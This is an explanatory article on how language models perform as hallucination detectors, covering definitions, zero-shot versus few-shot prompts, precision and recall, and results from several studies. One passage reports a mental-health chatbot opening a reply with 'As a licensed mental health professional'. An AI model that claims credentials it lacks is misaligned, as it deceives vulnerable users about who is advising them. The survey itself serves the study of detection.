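# Why language models miss hallucinations without examples, and what few-shot prompting changes

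## What does it mean for a language model to detect a hallucination?

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and their writing is fluent even when the content is wrong. A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that is false or unsupported by its source text. People can find hallucinations by checking the output against the evidence, but that is slow, so researchers often use another language model as a detector. A detector is a model or program that labels a text, or parts of it, as hallucinated or not. A language model's accuracy as a detector depends partly on how the request is worded, especially whether it includes a solved example.

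The word "hallucination" has changed meaning over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to claims that the original document does not support, and later it came to cover fluent text that is wrong about the world. The paper illustrates the resulting confusion with an example in which someone gives a model a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, then asks where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might call it correct.

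### Two tasks under one name

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test detectors, distinguishes source faithfulness from factuality. A statement is faithful if a supplied or retrieved document supports it, and factual if it agrees with the world. A detector that checks a summary against a news article has all the evidence it needs in the article, but one that checks a quiz answer without a document can use only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training.

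An invented example shows how the two tasks come apart. Take this short news item:

> Staff at the Eiffel Tower went on strike over pay on Monday, and the tower stayed shut all day. It reopened on Tuesday. Visitors with tickets will get refunds.

Suppose a model summarizes it as follows:

> The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, stayed shut on Tuesday because of a strike over pay. Ticket holders will get their money back.

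"Tuesday" is wrong on any reading, because the tower was shut on Monday. "Money back" is a harmless paraphrase of "refunds". The tower did open in 1889, but the news item doesn't mention the date. Someone checking the summary against the world would accept the date, while someone checking it against the item would have to flag it. The date is an unsupported statement, which means that a reader cannot verify it from the source supplied, whether or not it is true. Conversely, if the reporter had got the cause of the strike wrong, a summary that repeated "over pay" would be faithful to its source but false.

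Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, gave these faults names that many later papers use. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, as "Tuesday" does here. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document does not contain, like 1889. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

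Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is a fault at all. Maynez and colleagues argued that such additions are acceptable if they make for a better summary and fit both the document and the background facts. A good sports report, for example, draws on what its writer knows about the game. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, are stricter and count any information that cannot be verified from the source. Liu and colleagues would mark as unknown a claim that nobody can evaluate, without automatically treating it as a hallucination. One practical reason for the strict definition is that someone with only the source and the summary cannot tell a correct addition from an invented one. But it also has the odd result that a model must flag 1889 even if it recognizes the date as correct.

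The labels vary between tests. HalluLens, a more recent set of tests, uses "extrinsic" for responses that the model's training data does not support, rather than for additions to a document. Differences in results between such tests partly reflect different definitions, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out.

*Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Bodla, Bhatnagar and Yang, 2026) uses two datasets that illustrate the tasks. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, the detector receives a question, a snippet of supporting knowledge and a candidate answer, and has to decide whether the answer is hallucinated. FEVER consists of single claims, each labeled as supported or refuted. A model that receives only a FEVER claim has to judge it from memory. If the model also receives retrieved documents, the task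 becomes a source check, but the documents may be wrong or irrelevant.

### Asking with and without an example

After pretraining alone, a language model follows instructions poorly because it has only learned to continue text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

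Part of that further training is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with example answers so that it learns how to respond to requests (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Wei and Bosma (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, did this with more than 60 existing language datasets, rewriting each as a task with a plain-language instruction. They wanted the model to follow instructions for kinds of task it had never seen in training. A model trained this way is called instruction-tuned, and it usually goes through more stages afterward, such as training on human preferences between answers.

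With such a model, a user can simply describe the task. A prompt that does so and shows no solved example is a zero-shot prompt. For the Eiffel Tower summary, it might read:

> Below are a source and a summary of it. List every statement in the summary that the source does not support. Ignore anything that the summary leaves out. If there are no such statements, write "None".
>
> Source: Staff at the Eiffel Tower went on strike over pay on Monday, and the tower stayed shut all day. It reopened on Tuesday. Visitors with tickets will get refunds.
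>
> Summary: The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, stayed shut on Tuesday because of a strike over pay. Ticket holders will get their money back.
>
> Unsupported statements:

A one-shot prompt keeps the same instruction and puts one solved case before the case to be judged:

> Below are a source and a summary of it. List every statement in the summary that the source does not support. Ignore anything that the summary leaves out. If there are no such statements, write "None".
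>
> *Solved example*
>
> Source: Marie Curie's notebooks will go on display in London in May.
>
> Summary: The notebooks of Marie Curie, who won two Nobel Prizes, will go on display in London in May.
>
> Unsupported statements: Curie won two Nobel Prizes. (The source contains nothing about prizes.)
>
> *New case*
>
> Source: Staff at the Eiffel Tower went on strike over pay on Monday, and the tower stayed shut all day. It reopened on Tuesday. Visitors with tickets will get refunds.
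>
> Summary: The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, stayed shut on Tuesday because of a strike over pay. Ticket holders will get their money back.
>
> Unsupported statements:

A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples instead of one. These terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as GPT-3 could take in at once. Later users have mostly used fewer. Lambert gives 3 to 8 or more as the usual range in model testing, and Bodla and colleagues used two.

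Instruction tuning permanently changes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas solved examples in a prompt leave the weights unchanged and affect only the answer to that prompt. Researchers call this effect of examples in-context learning, though "learning" may be too strong. As Türkoğlu notes, Brown and colleagues left open whether examples taught GPT-3 unfamiliar tasks or only helped it recognize tasks from its training.

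Brown and colleagues singled out the one-shot case because people who hire workers online for a labelling job commonly show them one example. The content or format of a task can be hard to explain without one. The Curie example shows that a true addition still counts as unsupported, which the model would have to work out from the instruction alone. A model may also infer something unintended from an example, such as that every summary contains exactly one error. The few-shot prompt of Peisakhovsky and colleagues avoids this problem because its three solved summaries contain two errors, four errors and none.

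### The forms a verdict can take

The prompts above ask for a list, but a detector can report its findings in other ways. The simplest is a yes or no for the whole text. That is enough for someone who only wants to hold back bad summaries, but it doesn't distinguish a text with one error from a text with ten or show where the errors are.

Some detectors return a number. FActScore, a method from 2023, splits a text into small separate facts and reports the share of them that the evidence supports. The Eiffel Tower summary makes roughly four claims, two of them supported, so it would score about 0.5. *Ask a Local* (2025) describes a finer-grained method that gives each word of an answer a hallucination score and picks out the words whose scores lie a set number of standard deviations above the answer's average. A detector needs a cut-off like this, called a threshold, to turn any numerical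 score into a decision about whether to flag an item.

A list of the errors found is the most useful form for anyone who wants to correct the text, but it is also the hardest to grade. Peisakhovsky and colleagues discuss a summary that mentions "a record number of sales" when the source reports only that sales passed 250,000. One person might highlight the whole phrase, another only the word "record". In *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of model answers that draw on software tools, a highlighted passage counts as correct only if the text it shares with the human annotators' passage makes up more than 75% of all the text the two passages cover. Instead of highlighting, Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked for a short description of each error and had another language model match these descriptions to a list written by human annotators. A detector that describes one error three times gets credit for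 one hit but has made three entries, so repetition lowers its score.

We can turn a list into a yes-or-no verdict by counting a text as hallucinated if the list has at least one entry. The verdict can then be correct even when the list is incomplete or wrong. Suppose a detector flags 1889 in the Eiffel Tower summary and misses "Tuesday". It has found half of the errors, but its yes-or-no verdict is correct. A detector that wrongly flags "money back" and nothing else would also be scored as correct. Belikova and Rykov warn that headline scores from tests with different units of judgement are not directly comparable, even when they have the same name.

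### Scoring a detector

Suppose that a set of summaries contains 100 statements and that careful human readers have found 20 of them to be unsupported. These numbers are invented. A detector flags 10 statements and is right about 8. It has therefore raised 2 false alarms, missed 12 unsupported statements and correctly passed 78 sound ones. The usual measures follow from these four counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are hallucinated: 8 of 10, or 0.80.
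- Recall is the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags: 8 of 20, or 0.40.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.80 × 0.40 / (0.80 + 0.40), or 0.53.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the detector wrongly flags: 2 of 80, or 2.5%.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 8 + 78 of 100, or 86%.

An accuracy of 86% sounds respectable for a detector that missed more than half of what it was looking for. The figure looks worse beside some other detectors, also invented, on the same 100 statements:

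| Detector | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 10 statements | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 2.5% | 86% |
| Flags 30 statements | 16 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 17.5% | 82% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0% | 80% |
| Flags everything | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 100% | 20% |

A detector that flags nothing is useless, but its accuracy is 80% because 80 of the 100 statements are sound. The detector that flags 30 statements catches twice as many errors as the one that flags 10, but its accuracy is lower. Accuracy counts missed errors and false alarms equally, so when most statements are sound, it favours a detector that seldom flags anything.

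F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because an ordinary average can be high even when one of them is low. The ordinary average is 0.60 both for the detector that flags 10 statements and for the one that flags everything. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two numbers, so their F1 scores are 0.53 and 0.33. F1 weighs precision and recall equally, although a newspaper checking a story before publication may care far more about missing errors than about wasting an editor's time. F1 also doesn't show whether the detector that flags 30 statements has better discrimination, meaning that it ranks hallucinated items above sound ones more reliably, or merely a lower threshold. Precision, and therefore F1, also falls when errors are rarer, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

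The name "F1" can be misleading because researchers calculate the score in different ways. Some calculate it for the hallucinated items alone, as above. Others also calculate it for the sound items and report the average of the two, which they call macro F1; *ToolHACE* does this for its whole-response verdicts. The detector that flags 10 statements has an F1 of 0.92 on the sound items, so its macro F1 is 0.73. Even the detector that flags nothing has a macro F1 of 0.44.

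## How much do models miss when they are given no examples?

In most zero-shot tests, language models miss a large share of the errors that researchers ask them to find, but the share varies widely. GPT-4o-mini missed 98% of the hallucinations in one set of mental-health chats, while Claude 4.5 Opus missed 6% of the false completions in a set of computer code. In a few tests, models make the opposite mistake and flag almost everything.

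### Strong models that flagged very little

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a set of 900 responses to three tasks by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, both released in 2023. The models had to write a math word problem that met a list of requirements, judge whether a passage of evidence supported each part of a claim, and answer a question or point out a factual mistake in it. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students then marked which responses contained errors, spending about six minutes on each.

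The experts marked any objective error, including bad reasoning and ignored instructions, so the test covers more than hallucination. The claim-checking task comes closest to testing faithfulness to a source, and the question task depends on the model's knowledge of the world.

Kamoi and colleagues asked 12 language models whether each response contained an error. They used four zero-shot prompts and averaged the results. The table covers the responses that GPT-4 wrote, about 62% of which contained errors. Each cell gives recall, then precision, in percent.

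| Detector | Math problems | Claim checking | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 60 / 89 | 12 / 95 | 13 / 88 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 48 / 94 | 7 / 100 | 12 / 80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36 / 95 | 39 / 78 | 26 / 75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 75 / 73 | 83 / 62 | 79 / 65 |
| Human experts | 82 / 100 | 96 / 96 | 86 / 95 |

On the two tasks closest to hallucination detection, the newer GPT-4 caught about one faulty response in eight, though it was nearly always right when it flagged one. The human experts, who judged 35 responses from each task, caught between 82% and 96% of the errors with equally few false alarms.

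Llama 2 70B has the highest recall of any model in the table, but on claim checking, a response it flagged was no more likely to be faulty than one picked at random. About 63% of all responses in that task were faulty, compared with 62% of those it flagged. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 85% of the sound responses.

This contrast was part of a wider trend. Models that ranked higher in early 2024 on LMSYS, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots, had higher precision but lower recall on GPT-4's responses, meaning they missed more of the errors. F1 exaggerates how badly these models did. On claim checking, random flagging at the true error rate gets an F1 of 63% and the newer GPT-4 gets 21%, but GPT-4's flags would be much more useful to anyone who had to act on them.

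Recall also depended on which model wrote the response. The newer GPT-4 did better on responses from Llama 2 70B, catching 55% of the faulty claim checks and 62% of the faulty answers to questions. Claude 3 Opus did not show the same benefit, catching 33% and 13%.

Small changes to the prompt shifted recall for some models. Kamoi and colleagues found that listing "error" before "no error" among the possible answers raised average recall by 16% with one wording of the question and 27% with another. Asking the model to detect errors, instead of asking whether the response was valid, raised average recall by 17%. The effects varied widely between models, and recall barely changed for the strong models, which had the most room to improve.

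The team also read a sample of the models' explanations for their verdicts. Those from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were fairly good, but the open models often gave a wrong reason for a correct verdict. The open models' yes-or-no scores therefore overstate how many errors they located.

### Errors in everyday chats

ReaLMistake uses tasks that its creators designed to trip models up. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduces AuthenHallu, a dataset meant to capture errors from ordinary use. It contains 400 short English conversations from a public collection of chats recorded between April and August 2023. Each conversation has two exchanges, which gives 800 question-and-answer pairs. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of these pairs.

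The definition of hallucination is broad here too, covering answers that are false (157 of the 251), answers that contradict themselves or the conversation (9), and answers that do not fit the request (85). When a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead, the annotators labeled the answer a hallucination, although many people would call it an evasion. The detectors had no source document, so they had to judge facts from what they had learned in training.

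Ren and colleagues tested six open models released in 2024 and 2025. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Model | Hallucinations caught, of 251 | False alarms, of 549 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 181 | 155 | 72.11% | 53.87% |
| Qwen3 32B | 162 | 94 | 64.54% | 63.28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 125 | 107 | 49.80% | 53.88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 123 | 103 | 49.00% | 54.42% |
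| Llama 3.3 70B | 115 | 87 | 45.81% | 56.93% |
| Mistral 7B | 70 | 43 | 27.89% | 61.95% |

Only Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B caught more than half of the hallucinations. Gemma found the most, but it also wrongly flagged 28% of the sound answers. Mistral 7B was closer to GPT-4 in that it flagged few answers, but its flags were much less reliable.

A high threshold can't fully explain low recall. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B raised a similar number of false alarms, 87 and 94, yet Qwen caught 47 more hallucinations. Size doesn't explain the gap either, since Llama was the largest model in the test.

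A perfect score is probably not a fair target on this dataset, because even people disagree on the labels. When three annotators independently labeled the same 200 conversations, the average F1 between pairs of them was 0.74. The best single model, Qwen3 32B, had an F1 of 0.64 against the final labels, which is 0.10 below the human average and 0.36 below a perfect score.

Combining several verdicts did not solve the problem in either study. Kamoi and colleagues tried self-consistency, asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer. They also took a majority vote across different models, and separately added written evaluation steps to the prompt. None of these improved detection. Ren and colleagues tried three voting groups on AuthenHallu, and none beat the best single model on F1. They think the models tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote can correct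 a mistake only if most of the voters don't make it.

### Rare errors in mental-health chats

Hallucinations were common in the tests so far, but *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where they are rare. Its dataset contains 4,418 responses from mental-health chatbots, of which only 87, about 2%, contain a hallucination. Three annotators from different groups, such as clinicians, patients and caregivers, had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The paper also uses a public dataset of 994 mental-health exchanges, of which 243 contain hallucinations.

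The prompt defined a hallucination as something false, fabricated or impossible to verify, and asked the model to score each response from 1 to 10 without a reference document. Hussain and colleagues tried different thresholds and reported results for a threshold of 2, near the bottom of the scale, because it gave the best F1. Choosing the threshold this way required labeled data and favored the models, even though they saw no examples.

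Even so, they missed nearly everything:

| Model | Dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | New dataset | 1.000 | 0.093 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | Public dataset | 0.800 | 0.016 |
| o3 (2025) | New dataset | 0.107 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | New dataset | 0.146 | 0.154 |

By these figures, GPT-4o-mini flagged about five of the 994 responses in the public dataset and was right about four of them. It missed the other 239 or so hallucinations.

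GPT-5's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.146, against 1.000 for GPT-4o-mini, but the two figures seem to come from different mixes of data. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the new dataset was 54.6%, which fits a sample with equal numbers of hallucinated and sound responses. GPT-5's was 93.6%, which fits a sample where only about 4% were hallucinated. GPT-5's figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about 3% of the sound responses. If it had behaved the same way on an evenly split sample, its precision would have been about 0.82. Recall, which the mix does not affect, was very low for both models.

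In one of the missed cases, a user asked about a treatment for depression, and the chatbot began its reply "As a licensed mental health professional". The annotators objected to this kind of claim, but the model acting as detector gave the response a 2 and called it "mostly accurate". A chatbot has no license, though the rest of the reply may well be accurate. A single score for a whole response can hide one false claim among a lot of correct information.

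People also found these labels difficult. Hussain and colleagues recruited 233 people to judge responses and dropped those with an F1 below 0.2. The remaining 55 averaged 0.54, and the licensed mental-health providers among them averaged only 0.43. Some of the models' misses are probably cases on which informed people would disagree. This makes the dataset poorly suited to estimating how well models detect plain factual mistakes, though a detector that catches 2% or 9% of the errors is still performing badly.

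### Results for models from 2026

The best combination of recall and precision comes from a test on computer code. In *DELULU*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) removed a small piece from each of 1,951 real programs and paired it with a false replacement that refers to something that does not exist, such as an invented function or software package. For example, `df.remove_nulls()` looks natural in a program that uses the data-analysis library pandas, but pandas has no such command. The team ran both versions of every program to confirm that the original worked and the replacement caused the expected error, so the labels are hard to dispute.

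Eight models judged each version separately. Their prompt contained no solved examples, but it did ask for chain-of-thought reasoning before the verdict.

| Model | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.774 | 0.716 | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.860 | 0.803 | 13.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.934 | 0.836 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.849 | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.958 | 0.865 | 3.8% |
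| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.986 | 0.870 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.967 | 0.912 | 3.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.981 | 0.938 | 1.8% |

Recall was still lower than precision. Every model missed more false completions than it wrongly flagged sound ones, and for Claude 4.6 Sonnet the misses outnumbered the false alarms by about eleven to one. But a recall of 0.87 or 0.94 is far higher than GPT-4's 0.12 on claim checking. The larger and newer models also generally had both better precision and better recall than the small older ones, so the 2024 trade-off between the two did not appear here.

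These results may understate how well the models handle ordinary code. The team kept only pairs that an earlier panel of models had difficulty with, which removed the easiest ones. One of the eight models, GPT-5.2-Codex, was also on that panel, so its mistakes affected the selection.

On the other hand, each false completion contained one error of a known kind, and the prompt told the models to look for invented functions and data. A false sentence in a conversation can be wrong in many more ways. Performance also dropped when spotting the error required knowing what exists outside the program. GPT-5.4 judged both versions correctly in 95% of the pairs with an undefined variable, which a reader can spot from the code alone, but in only 68% of the pairs with a made-up package.

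*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev et al., 2026) compared nine small models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 E4B, Granite 4.2 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. The models had to decide whether a supplied text supported an answer, so the test measured faithfulness to the source. Qwen3.5 9B scored highest on all three datasets, with an F1 of 0.623 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, 0.755 on HaluBench and 0.655 on TRIVIA+.

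These results are not cleanly zero-shot, because the researchers chose among four prompts for each model, some with no examples and some with eight. They then tuned the threshold for F1, so the scores are a poor measure of how often the models would flag an answer if a user simply asked. The scores do show that the task remained hard for small models. On HaluBench, flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.62, and a word-counting classifier that saw only the answer, not the source, scored 0.64.

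Volodichev and colleagues also found that in HaluEval, which makes up most of HaluBench, the hallucinated answers are mostly long sentences while the sound ones are mostly short names. Ranking answers by word count would put a random hallucinated answer above a random sound one 97% of the time. The team removed this imbalance before testing, but high scores on the original HaluEval may partly reflect answer length.

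### Models that flag almost everything

A study of contracts found the opposite. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to insert flaws into real contracts, creating more than 7,500 altered versions. Some flaws contradict another part of the contract. One section might require a company to store data for five years while another requires it to delete the data within two. Other flaws conflict with the law, for instance by turning a duty to follow safety rules into a duty to make "reasonable efforts". Finding these flaws is similar to finding hallucinations, because both tasks involve looking for model-written text that conflicts with the rest of the document or with the outside world. The flaws are not quite hallucinations, though, since nobody asked the model to report facts or summarize a source.

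In the simplest test, four models answered yes or no to whether a contract contained any discrepancies. On contracts from CUAD, a collection of commercial agreements, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged between 90% and 96% of the altered contracts, depending on the type of flaw. That recall is among the best in this field, but the model's precision and accuracy were both about 48%, roughly the same as a coin toss.

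Those numbers imply that about half of the contracts were unaltered and that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged nearly every contract, including about 95% of the unaltered ones. On ContractNLI, which consists mainly of non-disclosure agreements, it flagged 90% to 99% of the altered contracts and nearly 90% of the originals. It could tell them apart slightly, but far too little to be useful to a lawyer.

This test warrants caution because it is unclear how the models saw the documents. Roy Choudhury and colleagues define the task as judging one document at a time, but later write that the models received both the original and the altered version. If a model saw both together, it is unclear what a single yes or no referred to. The arithmetic is consistent with counting originals and altered versions as separate items, but it doesn't show whether the researchers presented them separately.

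The labels may also be unfair to the models. They record whether the researchers inserted a flaw, but a real contract can already contain vague or inconsistent wording. A model that noticed such wording would be marked wrong for answering yes. This is more likely because the question asks about *any* discrepancy in what may be a very long document.

Two of the other models did worse than chance, with GPT-4o-mini about 34% accurate on CUAD and Llama 3.3 70B about 40% accurate on most types of flaw. To score that low on an evenly split set, a model has to flag the originals more often than the altered contracts. An inserted flaw seems unlikely to make a contract look cleaner, so the labels or the pairing may be wrong. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is less strange, but it comes from the same test and could be affected too.

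Models do over-flag elsewhere, as Llama 2 70B did on claim checking in 2024. In the mental-health study, the same prompt asked for both a hallucination score and an omission score, meaning how much important information a response had left out. On hallucinations, o3 caught 8% and raised few false alarms. On omissions, it caught 86% but had a precision of only 0.20. Based on its figures, it wrongly flagged about three quarters of the responses with nothing missing. This may be because one can nearly always think of something a reply might have added.

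Extra context can also lead a model to catch more hallucinations but raise more false alarms. In one version of their test, Ren and colleagues showed the detector the first exchange of a conversation before it judged the second. Llama 3.1 8B's recall rose from 49% to 61%, but its false alarms rose from 103 to 236. Qwen3 32B instead caught slightly fewer hallucinations, with better precision.

### The same model at both extremes

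Three of these studies tested GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024. The false-alarm rates for the contracts are calculated from the published scores. Each of the two contract rows covers one type of inserted ambiguity.

| Test of GPT-4o-mini | Errors caught | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-health chats, public dataset (Hussain and colleagues) | 2% | under 1% |
| Mental-health chats, new dataset (Hussain and colleagues) | 9% | 0% |
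| Code (Erfanian and colleagues) | 72% | 21% |
| CUAD contracts, conflict with the law (Roy Choudhury and colleagues) | 48% | about 82% |
| ContractNLI contracts, conflict within the text (Roy Choudhury and colleagues) | 92% | about 90% |

GPT-4o-mini flagged almost nothing in one test and almost everything in another. Its behavior depended on the material, the question and how the researchers turned its answer into a verdict, so it would be a mistake to describe it as generally slow or quick to flag hallucinations.

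Missing errors is the more common failure across these studies, and it affected models from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5 in 2025. It is not universal, and on some tasks newer models do better than the worst figures here. GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, both from early 2026, missed about 13% of errors in code. That result covers four kinds of programming error, so it doesn't measure how many unsupported statements the same models would miss in a summary or a conversation.

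## Why do models pass over unsupported statements?

Language models tend to pass an unsupported statement when it agrees with what they learned in training (their parametric knowledge). This is the best-tested explanation for why they miss errors. The wording of the question also matters. Other proposed explanations, such as a general tendency to approve, have less evidence, and much of it comes from related tasks like grading quiz answers.

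### True statements that the source does not contain

The main evidence comes from FINAL, a set of summaries that Peisakhovsky and colleagues built to test whether models can list unsupported statements. They took 1,650 summaries from DeFacto, an older collection in which people had explained why summaries did not match their source texts. They split the explanations into single errors and rewrote the vague ones. They then asked GPT-4o to suggest as many further errors as possible and checked its suggestions by hand.

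This work raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Errors also turned up in 128 of the 500 summaries that DeFacto had labeled as sound, so people had overlooked many unsupported statements too. The finished set has 1,405 summaries, 1,121 of which contain at least one error.

The team tested four models from 2024. With a zero-shot prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed 26% of the errors, GPT-4o 35%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 49% and Llama 3.1 405B 53%. Claude and GPT-4o were usually right when they flagged something (precision 0.78 and 0.70), while Gemini and Llama were right only about half the time.

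The researchers then read 150 missed errors from each model and sorted them into four kinds. They illustrate the four kinds with a short text about Hayabusa2, a Japanese probe that landed on an asteroid, collected samples in a "groundbreaking mission" and returned them to Earth.

| Claim in the summary | Why it is an error |
|---|---|
| The probe landed on Ryugu | True, but the text does not name the asteroid |
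| The probe landed on Bennu | False, and the text does not name the asteroid |
| The probe will return the samples | The text reports that it has already returned them |
| The samples are for groundbreaking research | The text calls the mission groundbreaking, not the research |

True additions like "Ryugu" were the most common kind of missed error for all four models. GPT-4o missed 150 errors, of which 102 were true additions and 17 were false additions like "Bennu". These counts alone don't show that true additions are harder to catch. If summaries contain many more true additions than false ones, a model will miss many more of them even if it overlooks both kinds at the same rate.

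Peisakhovsky and colleagues therefore checked whether GPT-4o recognized the details it had missed. They used P(True), the probability that a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. For each missed addition, annotators wrote a question that the added detail would answer. If a summary added the date of Neil Armstrong's moonwalk, for example, the question was when he walked on the Moon and the proposed answer was July 20, 1969. GPT-4o then chose between "correct" and "incorrect". The team ran each question ten times with each order of the two options and averaged the results. For the true additions, the scores clustered near 1, so GPT-4o mostly recognized these details as correct. But the team tested only missed errors, and GPT-4o may have recognized the true additions it flagged just as well.

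In the next, more informative test, annotators replaced the true detail in a missed error with a similar but false one. For example, if a summary correctly added that some protests were in London, they might change London to another British city. The source supported neither version, so both should have been flagged, but the false version was detected in 88.1% of cases.

Because the source was the same length and the unsupported detail was in the same place, this result shows that the original misses can't all be due to careless reading or a generally high threshold for flagging statements. The models seem to have checked the summaries partly against memory, although the prompt asked them to check against the text.

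The test leaves some questions open. The researchers selected errors that a model had missed once, and a second attempt might have caught some of them by chance. They don't report rerunning the unchanged summaries to measure how many. A false detail can also look odd for other reasons. For example, a march on Parliament fits London better than Leeds, even for a reader who has never heard of the march. The test also cannot distinguish a model that fails to detect an addition from one that detects it but classifies it as harmless.

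The same interference can produce false alarms. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to grade quiz answers against a reference answer, then swapped the reference for a wrong one. One wrong reference replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with someone who had never played football. An answer that named this person was now correct under the task's rules, and a grader only had to notice that the two names matched.

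Many models failed to grade answers correctly when the reference answer was swapped for a different one. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly swapped ones. The drop was largest when the answer matched the swapped reference, which means that models rejected answers they should have accepted. The drop almost disappeared when the swapped reference agreed with the model's own belief, so the models had understood the task. It was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which models probably learn less firmly.

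Together, the two studies suggest that a detector misses unsupported statements that agree with its parametric knowledge and raises false alarms on supported statements that contradict it. Models can make a similar error when they write. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), Llama 4 Scout received data that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and instructions to preserve every value exactly, but it wrote 1620, the real date.

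Newer models may be less prone to this. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points in any of the swapped-reference tests, and a version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering lost much less than the version that does not. Since all of FINAL's models date from 2024, its results may overstate the problem for current ones. However, the swapped-reference tests involve matching one name against another, which is much easier than checking every detail of a summary.

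### Asking for a verdict or for a list

FINAL also shows that the form of the question affects how much a model misses. Peisakhovsky and colleagues compared two ways of getting a yes-or-no verdict on a summary, both with chain-of-thought prompting. In the first, the model decided whether the summary was consistent with the text. In the second, it listed the errors, and the researchers turned the list into a verdict.

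The models did worse at deciding whether a summary was consistent than at listing its errors, even though a yes-or-no question sounds easier. Their precision was higher, but their recall and F1 were lower. The team also used the yes-or-no question as a filter, asking for a list only if the model had found the summary inconsistent. This cut the average share of errors found from 57% to 42%.

The researchers suggest that having to name every error may lead to a more thorough check. But the two prompts also differed in other ways. A list counts as a correct verdict even if its only entry is a false alarm, which raises recall without any better judgement. In the yes-or-no version, "yes" meant that the summary was sound, while the list version asked directly for facts that the text could not verify. A model that leans toward "yes" would therefore pass more summaries in the yes-or-no version. In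 ReaLMistake, asking for errors raised recall compared with asking whether a response was valid, which fits this explanation.

Models miss many errors even when told to expect them. In another comparison, the team gave the models only summaries that contained errors, and told them so in one version of the prompt. This hint raised GPT-4o's recall from 0.51 to 0.55 and lowered its precision from 0.77 to 0.70. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores did not change. Even with the hint, GPT-4o missed 45% of the errors and Claude missed 33%. Reluctance to criticize cannot explain all of these misses, because the team had already told the models that the summaries contained errors.

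### Guessing how strict to be

A short instruction such as "find unsupported statements" leaves a lot undefined. FINAL excludes 181 summaries because its builders could not decide whether a suggested error was really one. One summary stated that an astronaut had "left" the space station, but the text mentioned only that the time had come for his departure. Another called an accident "serious", while the text reported that the injured people had needed hospital treatment. In such cases, a model has to guess how much inference the user will accept.

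The right standard can also depend on the task. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether models favor their own answers when they act as judges, used a prompt that defines a response as unfaithful if it clearly contradicts the supplied context. Otherwise, additions are a fault only if the task requires an answer based on that context, as summarization does. Mentioning that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 would therefore be an error in a summary of the strike report but acceptable in a chat about visiting Paris. A model that applied the chat rule to summaries would miss the true additions that FINAL's models missed.

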